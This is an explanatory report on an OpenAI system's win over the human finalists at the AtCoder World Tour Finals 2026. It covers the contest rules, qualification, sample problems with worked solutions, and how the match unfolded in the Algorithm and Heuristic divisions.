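# OpenAI's win over the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026

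## The contest, its two divisions and the people who qualified

In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat all twelve human finalists in the Algorithm Division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals (AWTF), a programming championship in Tokyo. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A day earlier it had won the Heuristic Division, where the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's entry in 2025.

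AtCoder is a Japanese platform that runs programming contests, most of them online. The AtCoder World Tour Finals (AWTF) is its yearly onsite championship. For the 2026 edition, AtCoder invited 24 people to Tokyo, 12 for each division, and offered to pay for their flights and hotels. The OpenAI system took part in exhibition matches alongside the championship, so only the humans competed for the title and prizes.

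### What a contest problem is

A competitive programming problem is a short text that defines a task exactly, specifies the form and maximum size of the input, and sets limits on running time and memory. The contestant writes a program to perform the task and submits it to the contest's server, called the judge. The judge runs the program on hidden test inputs and automatically returns a verdict, such as "accepted", "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Nobody reads the code, so its clarity does not affect the verdict.

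The difficulty usually lies in the limits. Suppose a program has two seconds to count the pairs that add up to a target in a list of up to 200,000 different whole numbers. The obvious method, trying every pair, would fail on a full-length list because there are about 20 billion pairs, which would take about 20 seconds at a billion simple steps per second.

A better program sorts the list first, then adds the smallest number to the largest. If the sum is too big, the largest number cannot belong to any remaining pair, so the program drops it. If the sum is too small, the program drops the smallest instead. If the sum equals the target, the program counts one pair and drops both numbers. Every step removes at least one number, so the program needs at most 200,000 steps after sorting and finishes in a fraction of a second.

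That is a beginner's exercise. In a championship problem, a contestant may need hours to find the observation that makes a fast program possible, and must be sure it holds for every input the problem allows.

### The two divisions

The Algorithm Division consists of problems with exact answers, like the one about pairs. A program earns a problem's full points if it passes all the hidden tests, and nothing otherwise. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes the problems as mathematically challenging. According to The Decoder, Dębiak, whose contest name is Psyho, said on X that AtCoder's onsite Algorithm problems demand an extreme amount of thought but are then fairly easy to implement.

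In the Heuristic Division, the contestants all work on a single optimization problem whose best possible answer is too hard to find. A small example is writing a program that plans routes for 20 delivery vans carrying 1,000 parcels to 1,000 addresses, so that the vans drive as few kilometres as possible in total. Any plan that delivers every parcel is valid, and an easy one is to keep sending each van to the nearest address that hasn't received its parcel. Contestants compete to find the shortest routes. One common approach is to start from a plan like this, swap two parcels between vans, keep the swap if the total distance falls, and repeat until time runs out. A refinement called simulated annealing sometimes accepts a swap that makes the plan worse, because a program that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck in a mediocre plan that no single swap can improve.

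*HACK TO THE FUTURE 2026 (AtCoder Heuristic Contest 056) Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025), for one of the qualifying contests, describes the difference similarly, giving the goal as a better solution to a problem whose optimum is difficult to find. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, which introduced a benchmark of such tasks for AI systems, uses the same criterion, that the true optimum is infeasible to compute.

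An Algorithm contestant is done with a problem once their program is accepted, but an almost correct program earns no points. A Heuristic contestant can have a working program early on and spend the rest of the contest improving it, without ever learning how far it is from the best possible. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* explains that the standings during the contest are provisional and that the final ranking comes from later tests on entirely different data, so a program that does well only on the provisional inputs will drop in the final standings.

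### How the finalists qualified

AtCoder invited to the Algorithm final the 12 people who earned the most points in the 2025 AtCoder Grand Contests (AGCs). These online contests have no upper limit on rating, so even the strongest programmers can enter. The top 30 finishers in each AGC received points on a scale AtCoder calls GP30.

| Place | Points | Place | Points | Place | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
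| 1 | 100 | 7 | 36 | 13 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | 8 | 32 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 29 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 26 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 45 | 11 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| 6 | 40 | 12 | 22 | 30 | 1 |

From 16th place down, each place is worth one point less than the one above it. The gaps are larger near the top. A win earns as many points as five 13th-place finishes, so a single win can take a contestant most of the way to qualifying for the finals in Tokyo.

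People who tie each get the average of the points for the places they occupy. Three people tied for first would each get (100 + 75 + 60) / 3 points, a little over 78. If people tie for the last qualifying place, the one with the highest AtCoder rating at the end of 2025 qualifies.

People who write problems for a contest cannot compete in it, so their points for the year are scaled up. If the year's contests have a total weight of X, and someone helped to set contests with a weight of Y and scored S points in the others, their adjusted total is S × X / (X − Y). For example, in a year with six AGCs, someone who wrote for one and scored 100 points in the other five would get 120.

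The Heuristic Division used the same scale for the AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHCs), except that short contests counted half as much as long ones.

Finalists had to compete onsite, and if one could not come, the invitation passed to the next runner-up. This happened twice in the Algorithm Division, where Nachia and peti1234, who had finished 13th and 14th, replaced the people in fifth and twelfth place. Each had earned fewer points in all of 2025 than a single AGC win was worth.

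### The Algorithm field

The finalist profiles in AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* give each person's rating, which rises or falls with contest results, like a chess rating.

| Finalist | Country | AtCoder rating | GP30 place | GP30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tourist | Belarus | 3797 | 1 | 277 |
| ksun48 | Canada | 3670 | 2 | 266 |
| liuhengxi | China | 3285 | 3 | 205 |
| Kevin090228 | China | 3019 | 4 | 185 |
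| ecnerwala | United States | 3619 | 6 | 173 |
| jiangly | China | 3607 | 7 | 129 |
| tour1st | China | 3381 | 8 | 114 |
| turmax | "Other" | 3370 | 8 | 114 |
| noimi | Japan | 3177 | 8 | 114 |
| gblaasnicse | China | 3162 | 11 | 107 |
| Nachia | Japan | 3239 | 13 | 98 |
| peti1234 | Hungary | 3235 | 14 | 89 |

Gennady Korotkevich, whom many regard as the best competitive programmer of all time, is at the top of the list. Korotkevich first competed at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for school pupils, at the age of 11, and won silver that year and gold in each of the next six years. Korotkevich then won two world titles at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams, in 2013 and 2015, and in August 2024 became the first person to pass a rating of 4000 on Codeforces, another large contest platform.

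The best human in the 2026 final was tour1st, a contestant from China who had already played in the 2025 final and the 2024 ICPC World Finals. The handle differs by one character from tourist, the handle of Gennady Korotkevich, so readers of a match report could easily conclude that the OpenAI system finished directly ahead of Korotkevich. When AtCoder asked for the name of a competitive programmer worthy of respect, tour1st answered "Gennady Korotkevich (tourist)". Asked about hopes for the final, tour1st wrote "Reach Top 11". The contestant's rating of 3381 was the fifth highest in the field and almost exactly the field's average.

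Three others had ratings above 3600:

- ksun48 is Kevin Sun, as CodeChef's *Kevin Sun* shows, a Canadian who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). OpenGenus, a computing site, lists three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and second place in Google's Code Jam of 2020.
- ecnerwala is Andrew He of the United States. By the records of CPHOF, an online hall of fame for competitive programming, He won the AWTF Algorithm final in 2024 with 5,700 points and the Facebook Hacker Cup in 2021. He and Sun were on the MIT team that came second at the ICPC World Finals of 2019.
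- jiangly is Jiang Lingyu, whose Peking University team won the 46th ICPC World Finals, as Chai (2024), in *PKU teams dominate International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, reported. The pandemic had delayed that final until April 2024. Jiang had also come second in the Code Jam of 2022, according to OpenGenus.

Five of the twelve had also been in the previous year's final: Sun, Jiang, He, tour1st and gblaasnicse (AtCoder, 2025). Korotkevich was not on that year's list of finalists.

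The field was quite close to being the twelve best in the world, though some of the best were missing. A Codeforces ranking from the spring of 2026 has jiangly fourth, turmax fifth, tourist sixth and ksun48 eighth, but Benq, who was first, was not a finalist in Tokyo. There will always be such gaps when the field depends on one year's AGCs and on who can travel. Still, a contest with Korotkevich, Sun, He and Jiang in it is about as hard for a human to win as any in the sport.

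The finalists' answers to AtCoder's questionnaire suggest how hard they expected the problems to be. Kevin090228, fourth in the qualifying table, hoped to "ac" (get an accepted verdict on) at least one problem, and peti1234, who had once come fifth in an AWTF, aimed for a positive score. Korotkevich named a problem from an earlier AWTF as the hardest he had ever solved. Sun's stated ambition for 2026 was to "Lose gracefully to LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT).

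### The Heuristic field

The twelve Heuristic finalists were a more local group than the first twelve. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* lists eleven from Japan and one, nikaj, from Georgia. Nobody competed in both divisions. The leader of the qualifying table did not take part, so yokozuna57 moved up from 13th place. Dębiak, the 2025 winner, did not compete either, but terry_u16, the human runner-up that year, did.

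Some finalists also mentioned AI. The highest-rated of the twelve, nikaj (3332), gave the goal of "Not letting AI win", and yosupo said he had added ChatGPT Pro to the list of competitive programmers he respects.

### The model and its harness

The Decoder reported that Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the OpenAI system during the livestream of the Algorithm final as a model with a small harness to scale compute at test time. A harness is software that runs a model many times, tests the programs it writes and decides which to submit. Test-time compute is the computing power a system uses while solving a problem, rather than during training.

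Contest problems suit this arrangement because a computer can check much of the work. In the pairs example, the program that tries every pair is too slow to submit, but it gives the right answer on a list of ten numbers. A harness can run it alongside a fast candidate on thousands of short lists and discard the candidate the first time their answers differ. It can then prompt the model for a new attempt, or send back the failed case and prompt for a repair.

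Such a procedure can greatly improve results even when the model stays the same. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) tested GenCorrect, which generates many different solutions, evaluates them and refines them in repeated rounds. On the IOI 2025 problems, a small model already trained for contests scored 291 points without GenCorrect and 468 with it, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

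## The rules of the match between humans and AI

In the Algorithm final, the OpenAI system and the twelve humans worked on the same five problems for the same points. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the contest page, lists 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E, for a total of 8,300. The final lasted seven hours, according to Understanding AI, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026) lists the same length for a public copy of the contest.

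### Points, verdicts and penalties

AtCoder ran the final as a "full-feedback" contest, meaning the judge tested programs during the contest. A contestant whose program failed could look for the mistake and submit again.

AtCoder ranks contestants by total score. If two of them have the same score, the one with the smaller penalty ranks higher:

penalty = time taken to reach the current score + 5 minutes × number of incorrect attempts

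Suppose two contestants, Aiko and Ben, each solve A, B and C and so have 3,300 points. Aiko's third program passes 250 minutes into the contest, after four wrong submissions. Ben's third program passes at 262 minutes, after one wrong submission.

- Aiko's penalty is 250 + 4 × 5 = 270 minutes.
- Ben's penalty is 262 + 1 × 5 = 267 minutes.

Ben ranks higher than Aiko, although he finished 12 minutes later. With one fewer mistake, Aiko would have had a penalty of 265 and stayed ahead.

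The formula uses only the time at which a contestant reached their final score, so the order in which they solved the problems does not matter. A contestant can start with the hardest problem without a disadvantage in the tie-break, provided there is still time for the easier ones.

A penalty also never outweighs points. If a third contestant solves only A and D, and the second program passes in the last minute after 20 wrong submissions, that contestant still beats both Aiko and Ben with 3,400 points. D or E alone was worth more than A and B together, so someone who took all seven hours to solve D would have finished above someone who solved only A and B, the two easiest problems, in the first hour.

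With these five values, each possible total can come from only one mix of 900-, 1,500- and 2,500-point problems. The top-scoring human, tour1st, earned 4,300 points, which must have come from A, B and one of the two hardest problems. The Decoder reported that no human solved C or E, so the third problem was D. The OpenAI system won by 4,000 points, the combined value of C and E.

Each wrong submission added five minutes to a contestant's penalty, but the penalty only broke ties. Nobody equalled the system's score, so its wrong submissions did not affect the ranking. AtCoder's contest page sets no limit on submissions and no waiting time between them, whereas Heuristic finalists had to wait at least five minutes before submitting again.

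### What changed from the 2025 final

The 2025 Algorithm final also had five problems and the same penalty rule but was two hours shorter, as AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) shows.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 300 minutes | 420 minutes |
| Problem A | 800 points | 900 points |
| Problem B | 1,000 points | 900 points |
| Problem C | 1,400 points | 1,500 points |
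| Problem D | 1,400 points | 2,500 points |
| Problem E | 2,000 points | 2,500 points |
| All problems | 6,600 points | 8,300 points |
| First prize | 500,000 yen | 1,000,000 yen |
| Second prize | 200,000 yen | 300,000 yen |
| Third prize | 100,000 yen | 100,000 yen |

AtCoder gives more points to problems it expects to be harder. The expected difficulty of the first three problems hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. A and B were worth 1,800 points together in both years, and C gained 100. The other 1,600 points of the increase went to D and E, whose share of the total rose from 52% to 60%. AtCoder rated both of them above any problem in the 2025 set, and contestants had two more hours than in 2025.

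The same person, with the handle maroonrk, wrote the problems for both finals. Maroonrk competes at the finalists' level and was fifth in one Codeforces ranking, three places above Korotkevich.

In both 2025 and 2026, AtCoder also ran a public copy of the final, called a mirror contest, in which anyone could try the same problems. It did not affect ratings. In 2026, AtCoder withheld the mirror's standings while it was running and told finalists to go to the main contest instead. maroonrk (2025) announced that the 2025 mirror had no restrictions on the use of AI, so members of the public could submit programs written by any AI model, but their scores had no bearing on the final in Tokyo.

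The same post promised that AtCoder would not freeze the standings of the 2025 final. Some contests stop updating the public table towards the end to keep the result a surprise. Live standings let spectators follow the match, and contestants who can see them learn which problems have proved solvable. In 2026 Dębiak, the previous year's Heuristic winner, posted live updates on the match on X, including the OpenAI system's failed attempts, The Decoder reported.

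### What "exhibition" meant

AtCoder announced a "Human vs. AI" match, "featuring an AI agent from OpenAI", as part of the contest. It called the match an exhibition, which in sport means a match that does not count towards a title. AtCoder's announcement of the finals said the championship would crown "the world champion of AtCoder players". The OpenAI system had not gone through the qualifying contests and did not take one of the 12 places.

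The same scores therefore gave two rankings, with tour1st first in the championship but second to the OpenAI system in the comparison with the AI. The Decoder followed the ranking that included the AI when it called tour1st the runner-up. It also published an image that Dębiak had posted on X, with OpenAI at the top. For the 2025 Heuristic final, AtCoder had a separate exhibition table that listed the AI as OpenAI-AHC.

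AtCoder based the prizes on the championship ranking, offering 1,000,000 yen for first place, 300,000 for second and 100,000 for third. The title and the 1,000,000 yen therefore went to tour1st, even though the OpenAI system had scored almost twice as many points.

A human who defeated the AI and finished first would win a further 600,000 yen, the Humanity Prevails Award. If several people had outscored the AI, the best of them would have received 1,600,000 yen in all, and the next would have received the ordinary second prize. The winning human finished behind the AI and so did not qualify for the award. The wording of the rule also confirms that the AI did not occupy a place in the championship. If it had, anyone who came first would have beaten it automatically, and AtCoder would not have needed to require both.

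The award's name echoes a tweet by Dębiak, who wrote "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)" after beating OpenAI's entry in 2025. AtCoder offered the same award on the same terms in the 2026 Heuristic Division. OpenAI's system also won that division, so a total of 1,200,000 yen went unclaimed across the two divisions.

AtCoder's contest pages offered no prize for a win by the AI. At the award ceremony, however, the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division, Understanding AI reported.

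### OpenAI's sponsorship

OpenAI both entered the AI and sponsored the 2026 finals. AtCoder organized the contest and ran the judge. The problem writer, maroonrk, had written the Algorithm final before OpenAI competed in that division.

OpenAI had also been a sponsor in 2025. AtCoder's page for that year's Algorithm final included a sponsor message from the company but listed no match against an AI. OpenAI's entry competed only in the Heuristic Division that year. According to Understanding AI, the company's models were not yet good enough for the Algorithm Division.

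AtCoder doubled the first prize in the Algorithm Division between the two years. OpenAI was a sponsor in both years, so its sponsorship alone does not explain the increase. AtCoder's contest pages do not show how much OpenAI paid or what the money was for.

### The conditions of the AI's entry

Most public information about the OpenAI system comes from Borys Minaiev, the OpenAI researcher who spoke during the livestream. According to The Decoder, he said that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was due to release that Thursday, and that the system had no internet access.

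The system had no internet access, so it could not search for similar problems or published techniques during the match. It could still use what the model had learned in training, which for a large language model normally includes a lot of code and mathematics. Human finalists could likewise draw on years of practice with old problems.

AtCoder's contest page sets no separate terms for the AI, and Minaiev's remarks, as reported, do not settle several practical matters:

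- The amount of computing power is unknown. A harness that scales test-time compute could run ten copies of a model or ten thousand. Minaiev called the harness small, but a small program can start a very large number of runs, so that description gives no idea of the hardware behind it.
- There is no statement on human help. For the 2025 Heuristic final there was one: OpenAI's model ran completely on its own for ten hours under the same rules as the humans, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It is quite likely that the 2026 system also ran on its own, but the earlier statement cannot establish that.
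- The method of submission is unknown too. The harness may have sent programs to the judge by itself, or an employee may have passed them on. Nor is it clear how the system chose between candidate programs, or whether it had a limit on wrong submissions beyond the ordinary penalty.
- Minaiev did not specify whether the system could run the programs it wrote before submitting them.
- AtCoder did not specify how it would separate the AI from a human with the same score. The penalty formula would be the obvious way, but the award's terms require only that the human "defeats the AI". No human came close enough for this to matter.

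OpenAI had disclosed more about its entry at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the university team championship. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky had confirmed the entry could run code but had no internet access. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve problems and an experimental reasoning model solved the last.

Google also had an entry at that contest, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to Google, the system worked in a remote online environment under the organizers' guidance and had the same five hours as the humans, starting ten minutes after them. For the 2026 AtCoder match, updates on X about the OpenAI system's progress show that it was working while the humans were, but AtCoder's contest page does not give the time it received the problems.

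## The five problems and how the match went

The OpenAI system needed hours for two of the five problems, D and E, which were worth 2,500 points each. According to The Decoder, Dębiak called both unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards. AtCoder's onsite Algorithm problems typically take far more thought than programming. Two problems that finalists picked as their favourites are examples of this.

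### Hard to think of, easy to code

AtCoder asked the finalists about their tastes before the contest and published the answers in *Algorithm Finalists* (2026). The Japanese finalist noimi named problem C of AGC 023, an online contest from 2018.

In that problem, N white squares stand in a row, and there are N − 1 painting machines. Machine 1 paints squares 1 and 2, machine 2 paints squares 2 and 3, and so on. The machines run one at a time in some order, and the score of that order is the number of machines that have run when every square is first painted. The task is to add up the scores of all possible orders.

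With four squares, there are three machines and six orders. Machines 1 and 3 cover all four squares between them, so the orders 1-3-2 and 3-1-2 each score 2. The other four orders need all three machines and score 3. The answer is 2·2 + 4·3 = 16.

The problem allows up to a million squares, too many for the obvious program, which goes through every order and counts. That program works for four squares, but with 21 squares there are 20 machines and about 2.4 billion billion orders. Checking a billion orders per second would take 77 years.

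The solution is to fix a number k and count the orders in which the first k machines are enough to paint everything, instead of following each order individually. For this count, it only matters which machines are among the first k. They must include machines 1 and N − 1, because no other machine reaches the end squares. They also must not leave out two neighbouring machines, because the square between those two would stay white.

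So the chosen machines form a walk from machine 1 to machine N − 1 in k − 1 steps, and each step moves ahead by one machine or by two. The walk has to cover a distance of N − 2. If all the steps were single, they would cover only k − 1, so the remaining N − 1 − k must come from double steps. The number of possible walks is therefore the number of ways to pick which N − 1 − k of the k − 1 steps are double, which mathematicians write as C(k − 1, N − 1 − k). The k chosen machines can run in any of k! orders, and the others can follow in any of (N − 1 − k)! orders. (k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k.) This gives

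f(k) = C(k − 1, N − 1 − k) · k! · (N − 1 − k)!

as the number of orders in which the first k machines are enough. Some of these orders were already finished after k − 1 machines, so the number with a score of exactly k is f(k) − f(k − 1). Multiplying that by k and adding up over all k gives the answer.

For four squares, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 6, so two orders score 2 and four orders score 3, as before. For five squares, f(3) = 12 and f(4) = 24, so the answer is 3·12 + 4·12 = 84.

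The formula for f(k) simplifies to k! · (k − 1)! / (2k − N)!, and is zero if 2k is less than N, since k machines can paint at most 2k squares. The whole solution is then a short Python program:

```python
N = int(input())
M = 10**9 + 7
fact = [1] * (N + 1)
for i in range(1, N + 1):
    fact[i] = fact[i - 1] * i % M

total = previous = 0
for k in range(1, N):
    enough = 0
    if 2 * k >= N:
        enough = fact[k] * fact[k - 1] * pow(fact[2 * k - N], -1, M) % M
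    total += k * (enough - previous)
    previous = enough
print(total % M)
```

For a million squares, the full answer has millions of digits, so contestants only have to output its remainder after division by 1,000,000,007 (`M` in the program). The `pow` expression does the division in this remainder arithmetic. Everything else is multiplication and addition, and the main loop runs fewer than a million times.

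A finalist could type this solution in a few minutes. The hard part is having the idea to count by k and then recognizing the walk with single and double steps. The OpenAI system can write code much faster than a person, but on a problem like this its speed saves only a few minutes.

Contestants often look for such an idea by running the slow program on small cases. Here it gives 1 for two squares, 4 for three and 16 for four, which are consecutive powers of four. But the answer for five squares is 84, not 64, so a contestant who trusted the pattern after three cases would submit a wrong program.

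### A harder example

Kevin Sun told AtCoder he likes problems with "some hidden structure or meaning", and named problem E of AGC 076 as his favourite. AGC 076 was the last qualifying contest for the 2026 final.

The input is a list of up to 250,000 vectors, which can be pictured as arrows. The program picks some and lays them end to end. The value of its selection is the square of the distance from start to finish, minus three times the sum of the squared lengths of the arrows it picked. The program must find the highest possible value.

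Suppose there are ten arrows of length 1, all pointing the same way. Together they cover a distance of 10 and have a value of 100 − 30 = 70. One arrow alone has a value of 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than picking none.

Trying every selection is impractical, because the number of selections doubles with every arrow. A method in the style of the Heuristic Division, which starts from an empty selection and adds an arrow whenever that raises the value, fails on the ten arrows. Adding any one of them lowers the value from 0 to −2, so the program stops at 0 and never reaches 70. More sophisticated methods of this kind would often come close to the best value, but a program that only comes close scores no points in the Algorithm Division.

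It helps to ask what the best selection must look like. Let s be the arrow from its start to its finish. If the program took out a chosen arrow v, the value would change by

4|v|² − 2 s·v

where |v| is the length of v, and s·v is the dot product, which is larger the longer v is and the more closely it points in the direction of s. If the program added an arrow w that is not in the selection, the value would change by

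2 s·w − 2|w|²

Neither change can raise the value, because the selection is already the best. So s·v is at least 2|v|² for every chosen arrow, and s·w is at most |w|² for every arrow left out. Dividing each arrow's dot product with s by the arrow's squared length therefore gives 2 or more for the chosen arrows and 1 or less for the others.

That gap is a hidden structure of the sort Sun described. A program that knew s could tell which arrows to take without trying any combinations, and even a slightly inaccurate s would often lead to the same selection. The contestant can therefore look for one good arrow s instead of searching through all the selections. A complete solution needs further ideas to find s quickly, but the problem's wording doesn't hint at the gap, and a contestant who doesn't notice it has few other ways to approach the problem.

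Even finalists leave many problems of this level unsolved. When noimi and Korotkevich were asked for the hardest problem they had ever solved, noimi said there were still too many "AGC boss problems", the last and hardest in a contest, left to solve. Korotkevich named *Adjacent Xor Game* from the 2022 World Tour Finals and hoped the 2026 final would give him a new answer.

No human solved problem E, the last problem of the 2026 final. Andrew He told AtCoder that he had won the 2024 final by solving its last problem, *Colorful Stamps*.

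### The course of the match

The OpenAI system solved problems A, B and C early, then got stuck. The Decoder reported that Borys Minaiev, the OpenAI researcher on the livestream, compared its pace on those three with the company's tests on earlier contests, in which it typically solved every problem in under an hour.

| Time into the match | OpenAI system | Its score | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, probably within the first hour | Had solved A, B and C | 3,300 | |
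| 2 hours | Several failed attempts, D and E still open | 3,300 | Nobody had solved more than one problem |
| About 3 hours | Solved D | 5,800 | |
| Later | Solved E | 8,300 | |
| 7 hours, the end | All five solved | 8,300 | tour1st first with 4,300 |

Even the easier problems were hard. After two hours, none of the twelve human finalists, who are among the world's best programmers, had solved both of the 900-point problems. The system must have been ahead at that point, since no problem was worth more than 2,500 points.

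OpenAI's system could still have lost. The best human, tour1st, finished with 4,300 points for solving A, B and D, but had solved at most one of these after two hours, with five hours left. If the system had solved only A, B and C, it would have lost to tour1st by 1,000 points, and tour1st would have won the 600,000-yen bonus for beating the AI.

The system solved D after about three hours, bringing its score to 5,800 points. Even if it made no further progress, a human could overtake it only by solving D, E and at least one other problem. Solving A, B, C and D would only have matched its score. No human solved E, so solving D decided the match with about four hours left.

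The system solved E later, shortly after Minaiev left the livestream, according to The Decoder. The Decoder gave no clock time, so it could have been at any point between the third hour and the end of the seventh. The system beat tour1st by 4,000 points and would have won by 1,500 without E.

The win was therefore somewhat less safe than the 4,000-point margin suggests. The system needed to solve only one of problems D and E to secure it, but it had already failed several times on each, and both were harder than the problems it had solved in OpenAI's tests.

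### Different problems were hard for the humans and the AI

Understanding AI reported that the system solved two problems that none of the humans could. These were C and E. Observers rated D and E as the exceptionally hard problems, but at least one human, tour1st, solved D.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI system | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved early | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved early | Solved |
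| C | 1,500 | Solved early | Nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about 3 hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Nobody solved it |

The humans and the system mostly found the same problems hard. Both could solve A and B, and E was among the hardest for both, but they differed on C and D. The system got through C about as quickly as A and B and then struggled with D. No human solved C, but tour1st solved D.

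The point values, which reflect how hard AtCoder expected the problems to be, fit the system's results better than the humans'. The system solved the problems worth 900 and 1,500 points early and the two worth 2,500 points late. By those values, C should have been the third problem for the humans too.

Part of the explanation may be that D was worth more. Take a finalist who has solved A and B and has time for only one more problem. If p(C) and p(D) are the finalist's chances of solving C or D in the time left, D brings more points on average when

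2,500 · p(D) > 1,500 · p(C)

which is true whenever p(D) is more than 60% of p(C). A finalist with an even chance at C should therefore go for D if the chance of solving it is better than 30%. Someone playing for the title has another reason to choose D, because A, B and D beat A, B and C by 1,000 points.

This could well explain why tour1st solved D and not C, but it is less convincing for the whole field. Each of the twelve finalists had seven hours, and C was the natural problem to try for anyone making no progress on D. It seems more likely that C was harder for people than its 1,500 points suggested, and that some finalists tried it and failed.

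If so, something about C suited the system better than it suited people. C may have needed a long series of fairly ordinary steps, like a problem in AGC 075, another contest in the 2025 season. In that problem, each number in one list is paired with a number in a second list of equal length and halved that many times, rounding down each time. Contestants had to count the ways of pairing the lists that make the total of the halved numbers as small as possible.

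It is easy to see that the largest numbers should get the most halvings, but sometimes other assignments do equally well. If 7 gets no halvings and 8 gets three, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap halvings, the total is still 0 + 8 = 8. With 6 and 8, the same swap raises the total from 7 to 8. Two different numbers can swap without raising the total only if, after both have had the smaller number of halvings, they differ by one and the larger can be divided evenly by 2 once for each extra halving.

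The contestant then has to count all combinations of these trades. One solution goes through the halvings one at a time and tracks how many trades cross from each group of numbers to the next, with four separate cases. This is still too slow without a known technique for multiplying long polynomials quickly. None of these steps requires a sudden insight, but a person can easily lose track, or give up because AGC problems so often have a beautiful shortcut. A long solution is less of a problem for a system that can run many attempts and test every step.

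D may have been the opposite, depending on a single idea that tour1st happened to find. tour1st told AtCoder that they enjoy problems that "require interesting observations and are not too tedious". But the accounts of the match do not describe C and D in enough detail to show whether they differed in this way.

The scores show only that tour1st solved D. The other finalists may all have failed, so D was not necessarily easy for humans. If tour1st had not found the idea, the humans' results would have been in line with the point values on every problem except C. Five problems can show that the human and AI orders of difficulty differ, but it would take many more to show how they differ in general.

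The match contradicts the rule of thumb that AI solves the problems humans find easy and fails on those they find hard. Judging by the humans' performance alone, C was one of the two hardest problems in the set, but the system solved it before any human had solved a second problem.

### What OpenAI had expected

Minaiev said on the livestream that the result was pretty unexpected, The Decoder reported. E was still open when he spoke, and he said he had expected the system to solve everything, so he was surprised that it was having trouble, not by the win.

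He put that down to problems D and E, which he said were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen before. The team had tested the system on earlier competitions, so it would have known what their hardest problems were like. His claim also agrees with AtCoder's point values, which put D and E above every problem in the 2025 final.

Tests on old contests can overstate a model's ability, because people discuss the problems and publish solutions afterwards, and the model may have seen some of these in training. Nobody had published solutions to the 2026 problems when the match began, and the system still solved A, B and C at about the pace of the tests. The tests had therefore given OpenAI a fair idea of what the system could do on problems up to that level, but they were a poor guide to D and E, because the old contests contained nothing as hard.

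Minaiev also said that six months earlier, OpenAI would not have been able to solve most of these problems. By his estimate, then, a system from the beginning of 2026 would have solved at most two of the five. It would have scored 1,800 points if those were A and B, or 2,400 if they were C and one of the easier two. Either score would have left it well behind tour1st, so the same finalists would probably have beaten OpenAI on these problems in January.

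According to The Decoder, Dębiak wrote that the AI used to either solve a problem quickly or get nowhere with it, but that this was no longer true. Previously, a problem still unsolved after the first hour would usually stay unsolved. In this match, the system failed repeatedly on D before solving it three hours in, and later solved E after repeated failures too.

A little arithmetic shows why this is important. Suppose a system makes independent attempts at a problem, and each has a probability p of finding the solution. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

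1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 63% in a thousand attempts and 95% in three thousand. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. When a system solves problems either quickly or not at all, p is nearly always fairly large or practically zero, so extra time makes almost no difference. For problems D and E, p was apparently in between, in the range where more hours and computing power do lead to solutions.

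The real system may not have made independent attempts. It could have built on its failures, for example by keeping a partial result that held up in testing and continuing from there, which is closer to how a human finalist spends seven hours. The course of the match fits both descriptions. Either way, the long contest helped the system as well as the humans. In a two-hour final with the same problems, it would have finished with 3,300 points and left D and E unsolved.

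The system's win in Tokyo depended on being able to keep working on a problem after its first attempts had failed. An experimental OpenAI model had shown signs of this ability at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where it took nine submissions to solve the hardest of the twelve problems, which no human team solved.

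## From a narrow defeat in 2025 to a clear win in 2026 in the Heuristic Division

The Heuristic Division is a better guide than the Algorithm Division to how much OpenAI's contest AI improved in a year, because OpenAI competed there in both 2025 and 2026. Its entry lost to Dębiak in July 2025, and a year later its system faced a new group of finalists under similar rules. OpenAI had never entered the Algorithm Division before 2026, so there is no earlier result to compare with its win there.

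Understanding AI wrote that OpenAI was absent from the 2025 Algorithm final because its models were not good enough, although one of them came second in the Heuristic division. OpenAI's own view of its models at the time fits this explanation. *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (Edwards, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson who placed models like o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, among the top 100 in coding and mathematics contests, while only twelve people compete in an Algorithm final.

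All-or-nothing scoring also made the Algorithm Division harder for a model to compete in. A model that wrote decent programs and improved them by trial and error could come second in the Heuristic Division and still score zero in the Algorithm Division.

### The 2025 task

The 2025 Heuristic final ran from 9:00 to 19:00 on 16 July. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists its one problem, "Group Commands and Wall Planning", with a two-second time limit per test. Luogu, a Chinese programming practice site, has a copy of the full statement under the title *Group Commands and Wall Planning*.

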